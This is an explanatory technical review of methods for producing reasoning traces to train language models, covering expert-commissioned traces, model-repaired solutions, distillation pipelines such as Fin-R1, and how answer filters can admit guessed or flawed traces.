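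Across the 14 formats, the rank correlation between low intrinsic dimensionality and high accuracy was 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for a model with 1 billion parameters. Length predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of 0.31 for the larger model. The high correlation is partly to be expected, because a format that lets a model fit training problems with few parameters leaves little room to memorise them. Measuring intrinsic dimensionality takes up to 30 training runs per format. Measuring how well the model predicts the traces before training takes much less compute, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.82.

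When half the training solutions ended in a wrong answer, overall accuracy fell from 32.6% to 20.6% for the short format and from 42.0% to 29.2% for free-form traces from Gemma-3 27B. A filter that checks final answers would have caught all of these solutions, so the experiment does not measure the harm from false steps in solutions that end in the right answer.

Prasad and colleagues also found that traces made the model worse on some tasks. On puzzles such as rotating a coloured cube, continuing a number sequence and counting rectangles, training on answers alone gave an overall accuracy of 49.8%, compared with 38.8% to 42.2% for the three formats with steps. On algorithmic tasks such as converting numbers between bases, answers alone gave 7.7%, compared with 73.2% for executed programs. This broadly fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which found that chain of thought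 helps mainly in mathematics and symbolic tasks.

Sprague and colleagues mostly studied prompting, and models have changed since, but finance tests from late 2025 show a similar divide. Kang and colleagues asked models the questions in QuantEval with and without an instruction to reason step by step. With the instruction, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 55.0% on quantitative problems, but only from 82.8% to 83.9% on factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the quantitative problems and 4.8 points on the factual ones. A finance dataset that consists mostly of definitions and regulations may therefore gain little from added steps.

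### When traces crowd out answers

Too many traces can also hurt accuracy, though the best-known demonstration supports a narrower claim. Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained transformers on sequences of 40 examples that all follow one hidden rule. The rule differs between sequences, so the model must infer it from the earlier examples in each one. An example can show intermediate tokens or only the answer.

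The largest model, trained only on examples with intermediate tokens, scored about 0.93 when the examples in the test prompt also included them and 0.18 when the prompt showed only answers. The low score came from the mismatch between training and use. Training on a mixture in which about a third of the examples had intermediate tokens raised it to 0.78. For prompts with plenty of worked examples, Kothapalli and colleagues still recommend training mostly or entirely on examples with intermediate tokens. A developer whose users will paste in past questions with bare answers should include some answer-only sequences in the training data.

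### What training on financial data achieved

The evidence from finance is less controlled. Kang and colleagues started with DianJin-R1-7B, a model already trained for financial reasoning, and fine-tuned it on about 57,000 examples. Most came from three open finance datasets, and the team built another 7,000 to match QuantEval's format. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Training | Factual questions | Quantitative reasoning |
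|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.3% | 42.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 51.8% | 44.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 53.2% | 47.8% |
| Both | 52.2% | 48.4% |
| Human experts | 91.8% | 89.1% |

Kang and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning and factual recall. Recall drops by one point, from 53.2% to 52.2%, and only when reinforcement learning follows fine-tuning. The final model still recalls more than the starting one. They warn that gaps of one to three points may be noise, so both this drop and the 0.6 points that reinforcement learning added to reasoning may be noise.

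The five-point gain from fine-tuning is more convincing, but the traces may not have caused it. No version was trained on the same questions with answers only, and some of the gain may come from practice with the benchmark's format. Gains were larger on FinanceIQ, an older finance test, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 72.2% after fine-tuning and to 77.9% after both stages.

After both stages, the model was still about 40 points behind the experts on quantitative reasoning. Kang and colleagues' error analysis, which covers the tested models in general, suggests that more traces alone won't close a gap like this. Models often picked the right formula but then made arithmetic mistakes, confused units or matched the result to the wrong option. Using a program to do the calculations would fix some of these errors without new derivations.

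### A thousand traces, or none

In early 2025, three projects suggested that models could learn to reason without large sets of traces. *LIMO* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on hundreds of carefully chosen traces and beat models trained on 100 times as much data by 40.5 percentage points. The s1 project used about a thousand traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no supervised traces.

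These results mainly concern mathematics, and *LIMO* attributes its own to the mathematical knowledge the model had already acquired in pre-training. On this view, a few hundred traces show the model how to use that knowledge. Pre-training matters for R1-Zero too, because it was trained without supervised traces but its pre-training text still included worked solutions. The parity experiments show how reinforcement learning could find and amplify such solutions.

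Later work supports the general idea. The pre-training text of recent models may include solutions written by other models, so Microsoft's attempt to keep such text out of MAI-Thinking-1 is relevant. This account comes from Microsoft itself, and solutions written by people presumably remained in the data. Zhu and colleagues' results with CHIMERA also suggest that selecting data carefully matters more than volume.

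Not every set of a thousand good traces will work. The 50 carefully documented human solutions did not work as well as the output of a reasoning model, and the model that CHIMERA improved could already reason before the training.

### Unfamiliar tasks and answers nobody can check

Kothapalli and colleagues tested models on a task where pre-training is almost no help. They invented a puzzle in which each new string of letters is made by slicing and shifting two earlier ones, and they did not tell the models how this was done. Eight models from the Qwen2.5 family scored zero, even with 39 worked examples in the prompt. Two of the eight had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so general practice in writing traces did not help.

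The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on 1,000 prompts of 40 examples each, which together could contain up to 40,000 traces. Accuracy was 0.67 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 0.15 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.004 for the one with 0.5 billion. Traces made the task learnable for the largest model but did almost nothing for the smallest, which was limited by its size.

Most technical fields lie somewhere between school mathematics and an invented puzzle. Standard bond pricing is in many textbooks, so a few hundred traces may well be enough. A company's own rules for load assumptions probably aren't in the pre-training data. A developer can roughly place a task on this range by having the model attempt a few hundred questions several times each. If the model sometimes succeeds by a sound method, reinforcement learning can make it use that method more often. Otherwise,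 the developer needs traces or a better starting model.

This test requires answers that someone can check, and weak checks are a problem because each round multiplies the odds of a trace against a guess by the ratio of their success rates. That ratio is 1 to 0.5 for parity, but it is much closer to 1 for credit decisions. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that always predicts repayment is right 95% of the time. If careful analysis is right 96% of the time, the odds grow by only about 1% per round, and moving from 1:3 to 1:2 takes 39 rounds instead of one. An answer filter has the same weakness, because it would accept nearly every trace that ends in "will repay". For questions like this, good traces have to come from people who can judge the reasoning.

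## Getting steps from experts and published solutions

A developer can pay specialists to write traces, repair their published solutions, or have a model reconstruct the reasoning behind their papers and textbooks. The developer can also write down only an expert's general plan and put it in the prompt, which requires no training data.

### Commissioning traces from specialists

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, give an unusually detailed account of buying expert traces. They built DeR2, a benchmark that tests whether models can answer research questions using scientific papers, but the same procedure would work for training data. They recruited 81 annotators, all doctoral students at leading Chinese universities, and allowed them to work only in their own fields. Each item went through five stages:

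1. **Choosing a problem.** The annotator picks a theoretical paper from 2023 to 2025. Experiments, surveys and simulations are off limits, because their conclusions depend on measurements that nobody could derive.
2. **Writing the steps.** After reading the whole paper, the annotator writes a question, a short answer, a trace that connects them, and a list of the concepts (such as theorems and formulas) that the trace uses.
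3. **Calibrating difficulty.** The annotator tries the question on a model with no internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1. The model must fail all three attempts without the list of concepts. With the list, it must succeed at least once and fail at least once.
4. **Adding documents.** The annotator finds papers that explain the concepts, along with papers on the same topic that don't help. Only a benchmark like this one needs this stage.
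5. **Review.** A specialist with at least three accepted items checks that the answer is unique and that the trace uses every listed concept, then repeats the difficulty test.

The list of concepts makes the review easier. If the trace uses a theorem that is not on the list, or never uses one that is, something is missing. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 55.9% with the question alone and 75.4% with the list. The models still failed about a quarter of the questions when they had all the concepts, and worked steps could teach them the most on those questions.

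The difficulty test is also useful for training, because a model trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right. But the results depend heavily on the model. The calibration model had failed every question three times, yet the 14 models answered more than half of them correctly without help. Developers should therefore calibrate on the model they plan to train.

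Ying and colleagues let annotators use AI tools for brainstorming but required them to finalise the question and answer themselves. Models tended to pick a minor intermediate quantity as the answer, or to write questions with several defensible answers. The rule does not cover the trace, so a developer who wants traces without model-written text needs a stricter rule.

Annotators received 2,500 RMB (roughly 350 US dollars) per question, and reviewers received 350 RMB per audited item. At these rates, an expert audit of 60,000 items, about the size of the Fin-R1 training set, would cost 21 million RMB. Writing the items would cost another 150 million RMB, and each of the 81 annotators would have to produce about 740 of them, reading a research paper for each. Textbook problems would presumably be cheaper. At the same rates, writing and reviewing 1,000 items would cost 2.85 million RMB, which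 a well-funded project could afford.

One audit is not enough to establish whether a trace is correct, since the physicists in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot often disagreed about where an error began. Traces based on published papers, like other written-up solutions, also leave out how the researchers found the result.

### Repairing published solutions

Published solutions already exist, but many omit steps or contain errors. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *LOCA*, used language models to repair and check physics solutions. Their method, logical chain augmentation, works as follows:

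1. A model fills in the omitted steps, including unstated assumptions.
2. It splits each step into the principle that licenses it and the derivation that applies the principle.
3. One reviewer model checks whether each principle holds in the given situation. Another assumes that it does and checks the derivation.
4. If either finds an error, the first model rewrites the solution using their report. A solution passes after three clean reviews in a row and fails after five bad ones in total.
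5. The program compares the final answer with the original. If they differ, it sets the problem aside for an expert.

For the two-year bond from the introduction, the principle is that money grows by a factor of 1.04 each year, and the derivation is 105/1.04² = 97.08. A solution that divides by 1.08 has the wrong principle, while one that divides by 1.04² but gets 98.07 has a faulty derivation. Checking the principle and the derivation separately makes it clearer which one needs fixing.

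Fang and colleagues show how the method repaired an electricity problem from PHYBench, a benchmark of competition-level physics. Two long metal cylinders lie on the boundary between two conducting materials, so each cylinder is half in one and half in the other. The cylinders are connected to a battery with voltage U and internal resistance r, and the task is to find how the current changes over time. The materials store charge and let it leak, so the two cylinders behave like a capacitor C in parallel with a resistor R.

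The original solution left several symbols undefined and contained algebraic errors. If U is 1 volt and both resistances are 1 ohm, its formula gives a final current of 1.5 amperes, but this battery can deliver only 1 ampere even into a short circuit. The first review reported five faults, but one of its proposed corrections was partly wrong because it used D/2a instead of D/a.

The rewritten solution was much easier to follow but still wrong. It took the capacitance of two cylinders surrounded by a single material and used the full value for each half, which made C twice as large as it should be and R half as large. The current would have settled at 0.67 amperes. The next review caught the mistake, and the following version gave the correct value of 0.5, which a human expert confirmed. In condensed form, with cylinders of radius a and length L whose centres are 2D apart, the repaired solution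 is:

| Step | Principle | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | In one material of permittivity ε, the pair has capacitance πεL/arccosh(D/a) | Each material fills half the space, so C = π(ε₁ + ε₂)L / (2 arccosh(D/a)) |
| Resistance | In one material of conductivity σ, resistance times capacitance is ε/σ | With the two halves in parallel, R = 2 arccosh(D/a) / (π(σ₁ + σ₂)L) |
| Circuit | Voltages around the loop add up to U, and the current splits between charging and leakage | U = ri + u and i = C·du/dt + u/R, where u is the voltage between the cylinders |
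| Current | The cylinders start uncharged, so i = U/r at first | i(t) = U/(r + R) + [U/r − U/(r + R)]·e^(−t/τ), with τ = CrR/(r + R) |

Fang and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. The last column follows from their other figures.

| Problems | Wrong answers before (of 100) | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct answers set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
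| PHYBench, solutions by people | 20 | 59 | 1 (1.7%) | 22 |
| PhD qualifying exams | 22 | 61 | 1 (1.6%) | 18 |
| ABench-Physics, solutions by GPT-5 | 13 | 82 | 1 (1.2%) | 6 |

The method caught 52 of the 55 wrong answers but also set aside 46 correct ones. In a simpler check, Gemini solved each problem afresh and the program kept the answers that matched, which left 17 wrong answers among 189. A model and a published solution can make the same mistake. Fang and colleagues also ran the loop with generic instructions for both rewriting and review, which left 13 wrong answers among 221. Repeated review therefore seems to remove many of the wrong answers, and the split into principles and derivations removes most of the rest.

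These error rates are uncertain. Three errors in 202 accepted answers are compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The rate also depends on the model. On PHYBench, the method accepted 4 wrong answers among 61 with GPT-5 and 4 among 39 with DeepSeek-R1. Experts identified the wrong answers from the method's own rewritten solutions, so an answer counts as correct if both the method and the experts missed its error.

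The main limitation for someone building a set of traces is that the rates concern final answers, so they do not measure how many accepted solutions reach the right answer through a false step. Fang and colleagues also did not train a model on the repaired solutions. They did show that the repairs matter for evaluation. Gemini's score on the same 100 PHYBench problems rose from 42.0 to 50.3 after experts corrected the wrong answers.

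### Recovering reasoning from documents

Some fields have few worked problems but many papers, textbooks and reports. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, treated such documents as the product of thinking that the author never wrote down. They took 150,000 short passages about science and mathematics and another 150,000 from US court opinions. They then had Gemma2-9B-it, a small open model, write the thoughts that might have led to each passage, such as recalling a definition, weighing an option or checking for exceptions.

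The researchers put these thoughts before the passages and used the combined text for continued pre-training, which is more of the training a model first receives on general text. They trained Gemma2-9B, the version of the same model that had not been trained to follow instructions. For comparison, they trained other copies on the passages alone. They tested all the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the questions.

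| Training | All questions | Easy | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 65.8% | 73.1% | 41.3% |
| Science passages | 67.3% | 73.8% | 43.9% |
| Science passages with thoughts | 69.1% | 73.7% | 51.8% |
| Court opinions | 66.7% | 72.8% | 44.6% |
| Court opinions with thoughts | 68.1% | 73.0% | 52.5% |

The thoughts made almost no difference on easy questions but added about eight points on very hard ones. Adding thoughts to court opinions even raised accuracy on science questions, from 66.2% to 68.3%. This suggests the model learned a general habit of working through problems.

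But the gain may have other sources. Some of it could come from ordinary distillation, because the instruction-following version of the model wrote the thoughts. Some could also come from the test prompts, which included examples with thoughts between the same markers as in the training data, a format the comparison models had not practised. Extra training text is a less likely explanation, because the advantage remained when Ishibashi and colleagues compared models after the same number of training tokens.

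Ishibashi and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no strict correctness checks, but one of their own examples shows the risk. It concerns three number systems, F inside E inside K, and the claim that an element of K that solves a polynomial equation with coefficients in F also solves one with coefficients in E. The same equation works, because everything in F is also in E. The generated thought begins with the argument that the coefficients are in K, which does not prove the claim. The right reason appears only later, for a related claim. A model trained on this text learns the bad argument along with the good one.

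Nobody can tell from the finished text whether a recovered thought was the author's, because many trains of thought could have produced the same text. In another of the examples, a court removes price information from a public decision. The generated thought starts with a generic argument about confidentiality and then, with an "Aha!", arrives at the harm to the companies' competitive position. The judge may have started from that harm or taken the point from a lawyer's brief.

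A real test would need evidence from before the text was finished, such as drafts, laboratory notebooks or recordings of an author thinking aloud. Researchers could generate thoughts from the finished text alone, then count how many of the recorded decisions and abandoned attempts appear in those thoughts. They would need a baseline, such as thoughts generated from another author's text on the same problem. Asking authors afterwards is less reliable, since the surgical experts left out steps even in systematic interviews. Higher test scores after training show that the generated thoughts are useful for training, but not that they are authentic. Without such a test of authenticity, a developer should label the thoughts as synthetic.

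*Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept closer to what documents say. It used a language model to extract the argument of a passage as a reasoning chain, in which each link between two concepts has a label such as cause, prerequisite or contrast. In one of its medical cases, too much potassium in the blood stops cells from firing because the membrane does not return to the state in which its sodium channels reset, and the channels stay inactive. The team selected 48,000 passages from 117,000 textbook-level documents in 16 disciplines, including physics, engineering and economics, and extracted 43,953 chains.

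An extracted chain of reasoning is easier to check than a hidden thought because a reviewer can compare it with the source passage. A match shows that the author made the argument in print, but not that the author first reasoned that way. Extraction also can't recover steps that the passage leaves out.

There is little evidence yet on how useful the chains are for training. Pan and colleagues wrote a benchmark from them but left them out of the first round of training, which used 160,000 examples about individual concepts and relations. After that round, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 65.9% on the benchmark, compared with 62.3% for its developer's instruction-following version. The researchers then diagnosed each wrong answer and wrote new training examples to correct it, including step-by-step explanations based on the chains behind the questions the model got wrong. The retrained model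 scored 70.8%.

All nine models in this second round improved, by 0.8 to 32.7 points. But the new examples targeted errors on the same benchmark used to measure the improvement, and the model that gained the most had previously failed to follow the answer format. On related MMLU subjects, the median difference between the starting and final models was only 0.27 points. The experiment therefore does not show that extracted chains improve reasoning more generally.

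The DeR2 results are another reason to check extracted reasoning. Models answered 75.4% of the questions correctly when given the experts' list of concepts, but only 62.9% when given the relevant papers. When Ying and colleagues added the unhelpful papers, accuracy fell to 51.2%, lower than with no papers.

### Putting the expert's plan in the prompt

Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025), in *FinCoT*, put experts' reasoning plans directly into the prompt. They prepared plans for nine areas of the CFA exam, a qualification for investment analysts, and wrote each as a flowchart in text form. An AI research agent gathered material from public sources, and people with financial training checked and refined it. This took about two hours of expert work per area. The prompt presents the plans as a hint and asks the model to reason in one marked section and answer in another, with a brief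 check of its own reasoning. (A dataset that is also called FinCoT is unrelated to this method.)

The researchers tested nine models on 1,032 exam-style questions. Six of them show the range of results:

| Model | Question only | Generic step-by-step prompt | Structured prompt, no plan | Structured prompt with plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 62.0% |
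| Gemma-3-12B | 52.8% | 77.8% | 76.7% | 75.6% |
| Fin-R1 | 65.7% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 78.4% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Fin-o1-8B | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.4% | 77.2% |

In the best-known result, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 63.2% to 80.5%. But the structured prompt without a plan already reached 78.5%, so the plans added only two points. Even that gain may not come from financial expertise. When Nitarach and colleagues used a single plan for all the questions, the model scored between 78.9% and 80.7% depending on the plan, and a plan for economics questions worked about as well as one for derivatives.

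The plans' content may explain this. The flowchart for bonds goes from defining a purpose and analysing the economy to making recommendations and reviewing performance. It describes how to manage a bond portfolio and has no step for discounting, so it would not help much with pricing the two-year bond. A more specific plan might do better.

Nitarach and colleagues conclude that expert plans help most when a model has no financial training, and suggest that a detailed plan can interfere with the way a trained model already reasons. But Qwen2.5-7B had no financial training and did much better without the plans. On six of the nine models, at least one of the prompts without expert plans gave higher accuracy than prompting with them.

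The plans had a larger effect on the length of the answer. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote an average of 380 tokens with the plans, compared with 3,420 with the structured prompt alone. For the same model in its reasoning mode, the average fell only from 1,350 to 1,230. Shorter traces take less compute to generate and less time to read, and Nitarach and colleagues also consider them clearer. However, shorter traces may leave out steps that a reader needs.

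### Cost, coverage and typical faults

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned traces | 2,850 RMB per item at DeR2 rates, with one audit | Any subject with available specialists, usually in small numbers | Omitted steps, disagreement between reviewers |
| Repaired solutions | Repeated model calls, plus experts for the problems set aside | Subjects with published solutions | Rejected correct answers, errors that the reviewer models also miss |
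| Hidden thoughts | Model calls for each passage | Almost any expert text | Invented thought processes, false steps |
| Extracted chains | Model calls to select passages and extract arguments | Subjects with good textbooks or papers | Missing unstated steps, misread passages |
| Plans in the prompt | About two hours of expert work per area, plus longer prompts | Tasks with a standard procedure | Plans that are too general or conflict with the model's own method |

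A developer can save money by having experts audit only the items that LOCA sets aside. LOCA set aside 98 of the 300 physics problems. If it set aside the same share of the 60,000 items in the cost illustration, experts would audit 19,600 of them for about 6.9 million RMB, instead of 21 million for the full set. The items LOCA accepted would still include around 600 wrong answers.

This saving depends on having solutions to repair. The developer may have to commission traces for a company's own rules on load assumptions. A small set of traces is also hard to expand cheaply, as Li and colleagues found when they had models imitate their gold traces.

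## Getting steps from a stronger model

Distillation is the usual way to get many traces. Liu and colleagues published the prompts and filter tests behind their finance model, Fin-R1, so readers can see where faults can arise.

### From questions to a student

Their procedure had five stages:

1. They collected questions with known answers from nine open finance datasets and their own set of examination questions.
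2. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, wrote a trace and an answer for each question.
3. They applied an answer filter. Where the wording of an answer could vary, another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.
4. The same model judged the reasoning in the remaining traces, and the researchers kept those with full marks.
5. They fine-tuned the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the result, then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO.

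The ten sources had about 871,000 entries and the finished dataset has 60,091, or 7%. The published counts do not show how many traces failed at each stage. Over half of the dataset's entries lack complex reasoning, and nearly all of those come from one source, FinCorpus.

The filter's accuracy depends on the kind of answer it checks. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen's decisions with human ones on 100 questions from FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial data, and repeated the test five times. Qwen was right 99.6% of the time. But the pipeline relied on Qwen mainly for subjective questions, where it is harder to judge whether two answers agree. Qwen's error rate also rose from 0.4% to 8% when the prompt included the question as well as the two answers. The prompt also has Qwen accept a number that matches the known answer after rounding, so 1.98 counts as 2, which could let through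 a small error such as the missing compounding in the bond trace.

In the fourth stage, a trace had to meet all seven criteria, each worth one point. Two criteria concern logic and require the steps to agree with one another and to fit the known answer without major errors or omissions. The other five require the trace to have at least three steps, share terms with the known answer, avoid repetition, stay within the subject and follow the instructions. A fluent trace with one false step can easily meet these five, so rejecting it depends on the judge noticing the error. Liu and colleagues report close agreement between the judge and people, but they compared them on only 20 traces. Even perfect agreement on 20 traces would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14%. An overall score also doesn't show where a trace goes wrong, which would require scoring single steps.

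### What the training added

Liu and colleagues tested versions of the student with one of the two training stages removed. Among their benchmarks, FinQA and ConvFinQA require calculations, Ant-Finance mostly tests knowledge, TFNS tests sentiment classification of financial tweets, and Finance-Instruct has open-ended questions.

| Model | FinQA | ConvFinQA | Ant-Finance | TFNS | Finance-Instruct | Average |
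|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 62.1 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 73.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 61.4 | 71.9 |
| Both (Fin-R1) | 76.0 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 75.2 |
| Teacher (DeepSeek-R1) | 71.0 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 78.2 |

Fin-R1, a student with 7 billion parameters, came within three points of its 671-billion-parameter teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and beat it on both calculation tests. However, all five benchmarks also supplied training questions, so Fin-R1 had trained on their formats and the teacher may not have. Fin-R1 also did worse than its starting model on Ant-Finance. Liu and colleagues say that Fin-R1 outperformed the best existing models of its size by more than 17 points, but that is its lead over another 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, which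 averaged 58.0. Its lead over its starting model is 9.6 points.

Liu and colleagues credit the traces for the advantage of fine-tuning over reinforcement learning alone, but their ablations cannot confirm this because they did not train a version on the same questions and answers without traces. The further gain from adding reinforcement learning is also hard to attribute, because that stage added harder questions as well as more training. It restored the questions that the answer filter had removed because the teacher got them wrong.

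### Transparency inferred from the format

Liu and colleagues claim that their two stages make the reasoning process transparent. They cite the readable reasoning in the training data and the scoring in the reinforcement learning stage, which gives one point for correct format and another for a correct answer. To earn the format point, the model must put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. A program can check this without examining the content of the reasoning.

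Fin-R1's developers inferred from the visible format of its traces that its reasoning was transparent. They did not test this by having people rate how readable the traces were, measuring how often the steps were correct, or altering steps to see whether the answers changed.

Two outputs printed in the paper show why that inference is weak. The question asks for the price-to-earnings ratio of a company with a net profit of 2 million yuan and 500,000 shares priced at 40 yuan each. Earnings per share are 4 yuan, so the ratio is 10. The version trained only with reinforcement learning produced a jumble of financial terms with "apple banana" in the middle and gave the ratio as 4. The version trained only by fine-tuning wrote a readable trace that correctly worked out 4 yuan per share and 40/4 = 10, but then concluded that the ratio was 100.

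Fin-R1 itself answered the question correctly, and single examples do not show how often either fault occurs. Training a student model on a teacher's traces gives some reason to expect similar traces from the student, though readers would have to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's style is easy to follow.

### Which financial traces are useful

In *Agentar-DeepFinance-100K*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same starting model as Fin-R1 on the same questions with and without traces, a comparison missing from the Fin-R1 ablations. Their dataset, built at the Chinese company Ant Group, has about 115,000 entries.

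Traces mattered most on hard questions, which they defined as those that stronger models got wrong. Training on hard questions without traces left accuracy on FinQA almost unchanged, at 63.0% compared with 63.5% before. On Fin-Eva, a test with multiple-choice and true/false questions, it lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 75.8%. With traces, the same questions raised the two scores to 69.3% and 86.0%. On simple questions, adding traces was worth only about one point. The type of task made a similar difference:

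| Task | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 31.7% | 61.2% |
| Text generation | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Analysis and interpretation | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Compliance and security | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Knowledge questions | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Language processing, such as classifying text | 76.7% | 77.2% |

The text generation row is based on fewer than about 60 test questions. Over 70% of the dataset belongs to the last two categories, where traces added less than a point, so a developer with a limited budget would do better to buy traces for calculations and analysis. These figures may understate the benefit of steps. Answers in this dataset often include a short explanation, and if the versions without traces kept those explanations, they were not trained on bare answers.

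Zhao and colleagues then compared three teachers on the same 25,000 questions. Each teacher made four attempts at every question, and the researchers kept the questions it answered correctly at least once.

| Teacher | Teacher's FinQA score | Questions kept | Average trace length | Student's FinQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4% | 21,040 | 1,565 | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 74.5% | 20,322 | 1,523 | 66.4% |
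| QwQ-Plus | 73.0% | 19,323 | 1,796 | 68.8% |

The teacher with the lowest FinQA score and the fewest usable questions produced the best student. Zhao and colleagues suggest this was because its traces were longer, and they tested the idea by having QwQ-Plus write shorter ones. Cutting the average length by 8% lowered the student's FinQA score by 3.7 points, but cutting it by 25% lowered the score by only 3.2. If length were the reason, the larger cut should have lowered the score more.

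Their figures for length are also inconsistent. What appears to be the same set of long QwQ-Plus traces averages 1,796 in one comparison and 1,352 in the other. If the lower figure is right, these traces are shorter than DeepSeek-R1's. The students also differed little on Fin-Eva, where the three teachers' scores were within 0.3 points of one another. The results do support the weaker conclusion that a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well its students will do. A developer can instead train small students on a few thousand traces from each candidate and compare the students.

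### Expanding human solutions

A teacher can also start from a human-written solution. Cai, Yang and Li (2025), in *System-2 Mathematical Reasoning via Enriched Instruction Tuning*, gave GPT-4 about 15,000 mathematics problems with their human solutions. They told it to add a short plan at the start and fill the gaps between steps without changing the method, the formulas or the results.

In one problem, Krista puts 1 cent into her bank on a Sunday and doubles the deposit each day. On what day of the week does the total first exceed $2? The human solution goes almost directly from the formula for a geometric series to an inequality. GPT-4's version adds that the common ratio is 2 because the deposit doubles, defines each symbol, and states that the goal is to find the smallest number of days that brings the total above 200 cents.

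Cai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, on the human solutions and on enriched versions of them:

| Training solutions | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| As people wrote them | 14.9% | 67.3% |
| With a plan added | 17.2% | 72.0% |
| With missing steps added | 19.5% | 76.3% |
| With both | 21.3% | 78.8% |

The number of problems was the same in each row, so the gains come from the added text. These gains fit the earlier evidence that models learn less when experts leave things out. A current model may gain less, because it has probably already seen many detailed solutions.

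The quality checks are weaker. Cai and colleagues report that 99.7% of the enriched solutions kept the original answer, whereas GPT-4 got 71.5% of answers right on its own. But GPT-4 was given the answers when it enriched the solutions, so this is little evidence of the quality of the added steps. The other check was perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A false step can also have low perplexity.

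The plan for Krista's problem contains the kind of error that both checks miss. It recommends finding the smallest power of 2 above the target, but the total after n days is 2ⁿ − 1 cents. For a target of $2, this makes no difference, because the total reaches 255 cents on day 8. For a target of $2.55, the plan also gives day 8, when Krista has exactly $2.55, not more. The steps that follow use the right formula, but a model trained on this solution also learns the wrong shortcut.

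### How guesses pass an answer filter

Suppose a teacher can solve half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Out of 100 questions, it solves 50 and guesses another 12.5 correctly on average. The filter passes 62.5% of its traces, and a fifth of those rest on guesses. The guesses may come with several paragraphs of plausible reasoning, which the student then learns to imitate.

More generally, if the teacher solves a share s of the questions and each has k options, guesses make up

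(1 − s) / (1 − s + ks)

of the traces that pass. With two options instead of four, the share rises from a fifth to a third. If the teacher can solve only a fifth of the four-option questions, half the surviving traces are guesses. The filter is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where Zhao and colleagues found traces most valuable.

Repeated sampling can make this worse. A teacher that guesses independently four times hits the right option at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If the developer keeps one correct trace per question, the dataset contains 34 correct guesses alongside the 50 solved questions, so guesses make up 41% of it. Requiring all four attempts to be right cuts that share to 0.4%, but it also discards questions that the teacher sometimes solves by a sound method. This stricter rule doesn't help much when the teacher repeats the same guess on every attempt,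 because a quarter of those guesses will still pass.

At least 11% of the Fin-R1 data could have this problem, because it comes from sources that Liu and colleagues list as multiple-choice, true/false or sentiment questions. A random guess at whether a tweet is bullish, bearish or neutral passes a third of the time.

For calculations, the developer can remove the multiple-choice options and ask for the number, because a teacher model is very unlikely to guess an answer such as 101.89. This does not work for judgements with only two or three possible answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Fin-R1 has to say whether a heavily indebted company is at high risk of default, and the recorded answer is yes. Its trace includes the claim that the company cannot easily refinance 200 million yuan of debt due in six months, but the question gives no information about the company's access to credit.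 A filter that checks only the final answer would accept that trace as readily as one based solely on the ratios given.

An answer filter can also discard useful traces. QwQ-Plus failed all four attempts at 1,337 of about 5,000 FinQA training questions. When Zhao and colleagues trained a student on these failed attempts, its accuracy improved. In the GSM8K experiments, by contrast, training on wrong solutions to half the problems sharply reduced accuracy. The results may differ because the FinQA data had a smaller proportion of wrong solutions, or because some failed attempts used a sound method and went wrong only in the last calculation. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

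### Traces written with the answer in view

Some developers show the teacher the answer to get traces for questions it cannot solve. Zhao and colleagues did so for the 1,337 questions the teacher had failed. Their method, self-corrective rewriting, has the teacher compare its wrong answer with the right one, write a reflection on what may have gone wrong, and continue to a new answer. If the new answer is wrong, the process repeats up to a limit. The final trace contains the original attempt, the reflections and the corrections in order. This produced traces with correct answers for 862 questions, and adding them to the training data raised accuracy by 1.74 points.

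A teacher model given the answer can choose steps to fit it. An ordinary filter uses the answer only to select among traces the teacher has already written. If q is the question, a the answer and c the trace, a teacher given the answer samples from p(c | q, a), while the student has to sample from p(c | q). If a step makes sense only to someone who knows the answer, the student learns to take that step without the information that justified it.

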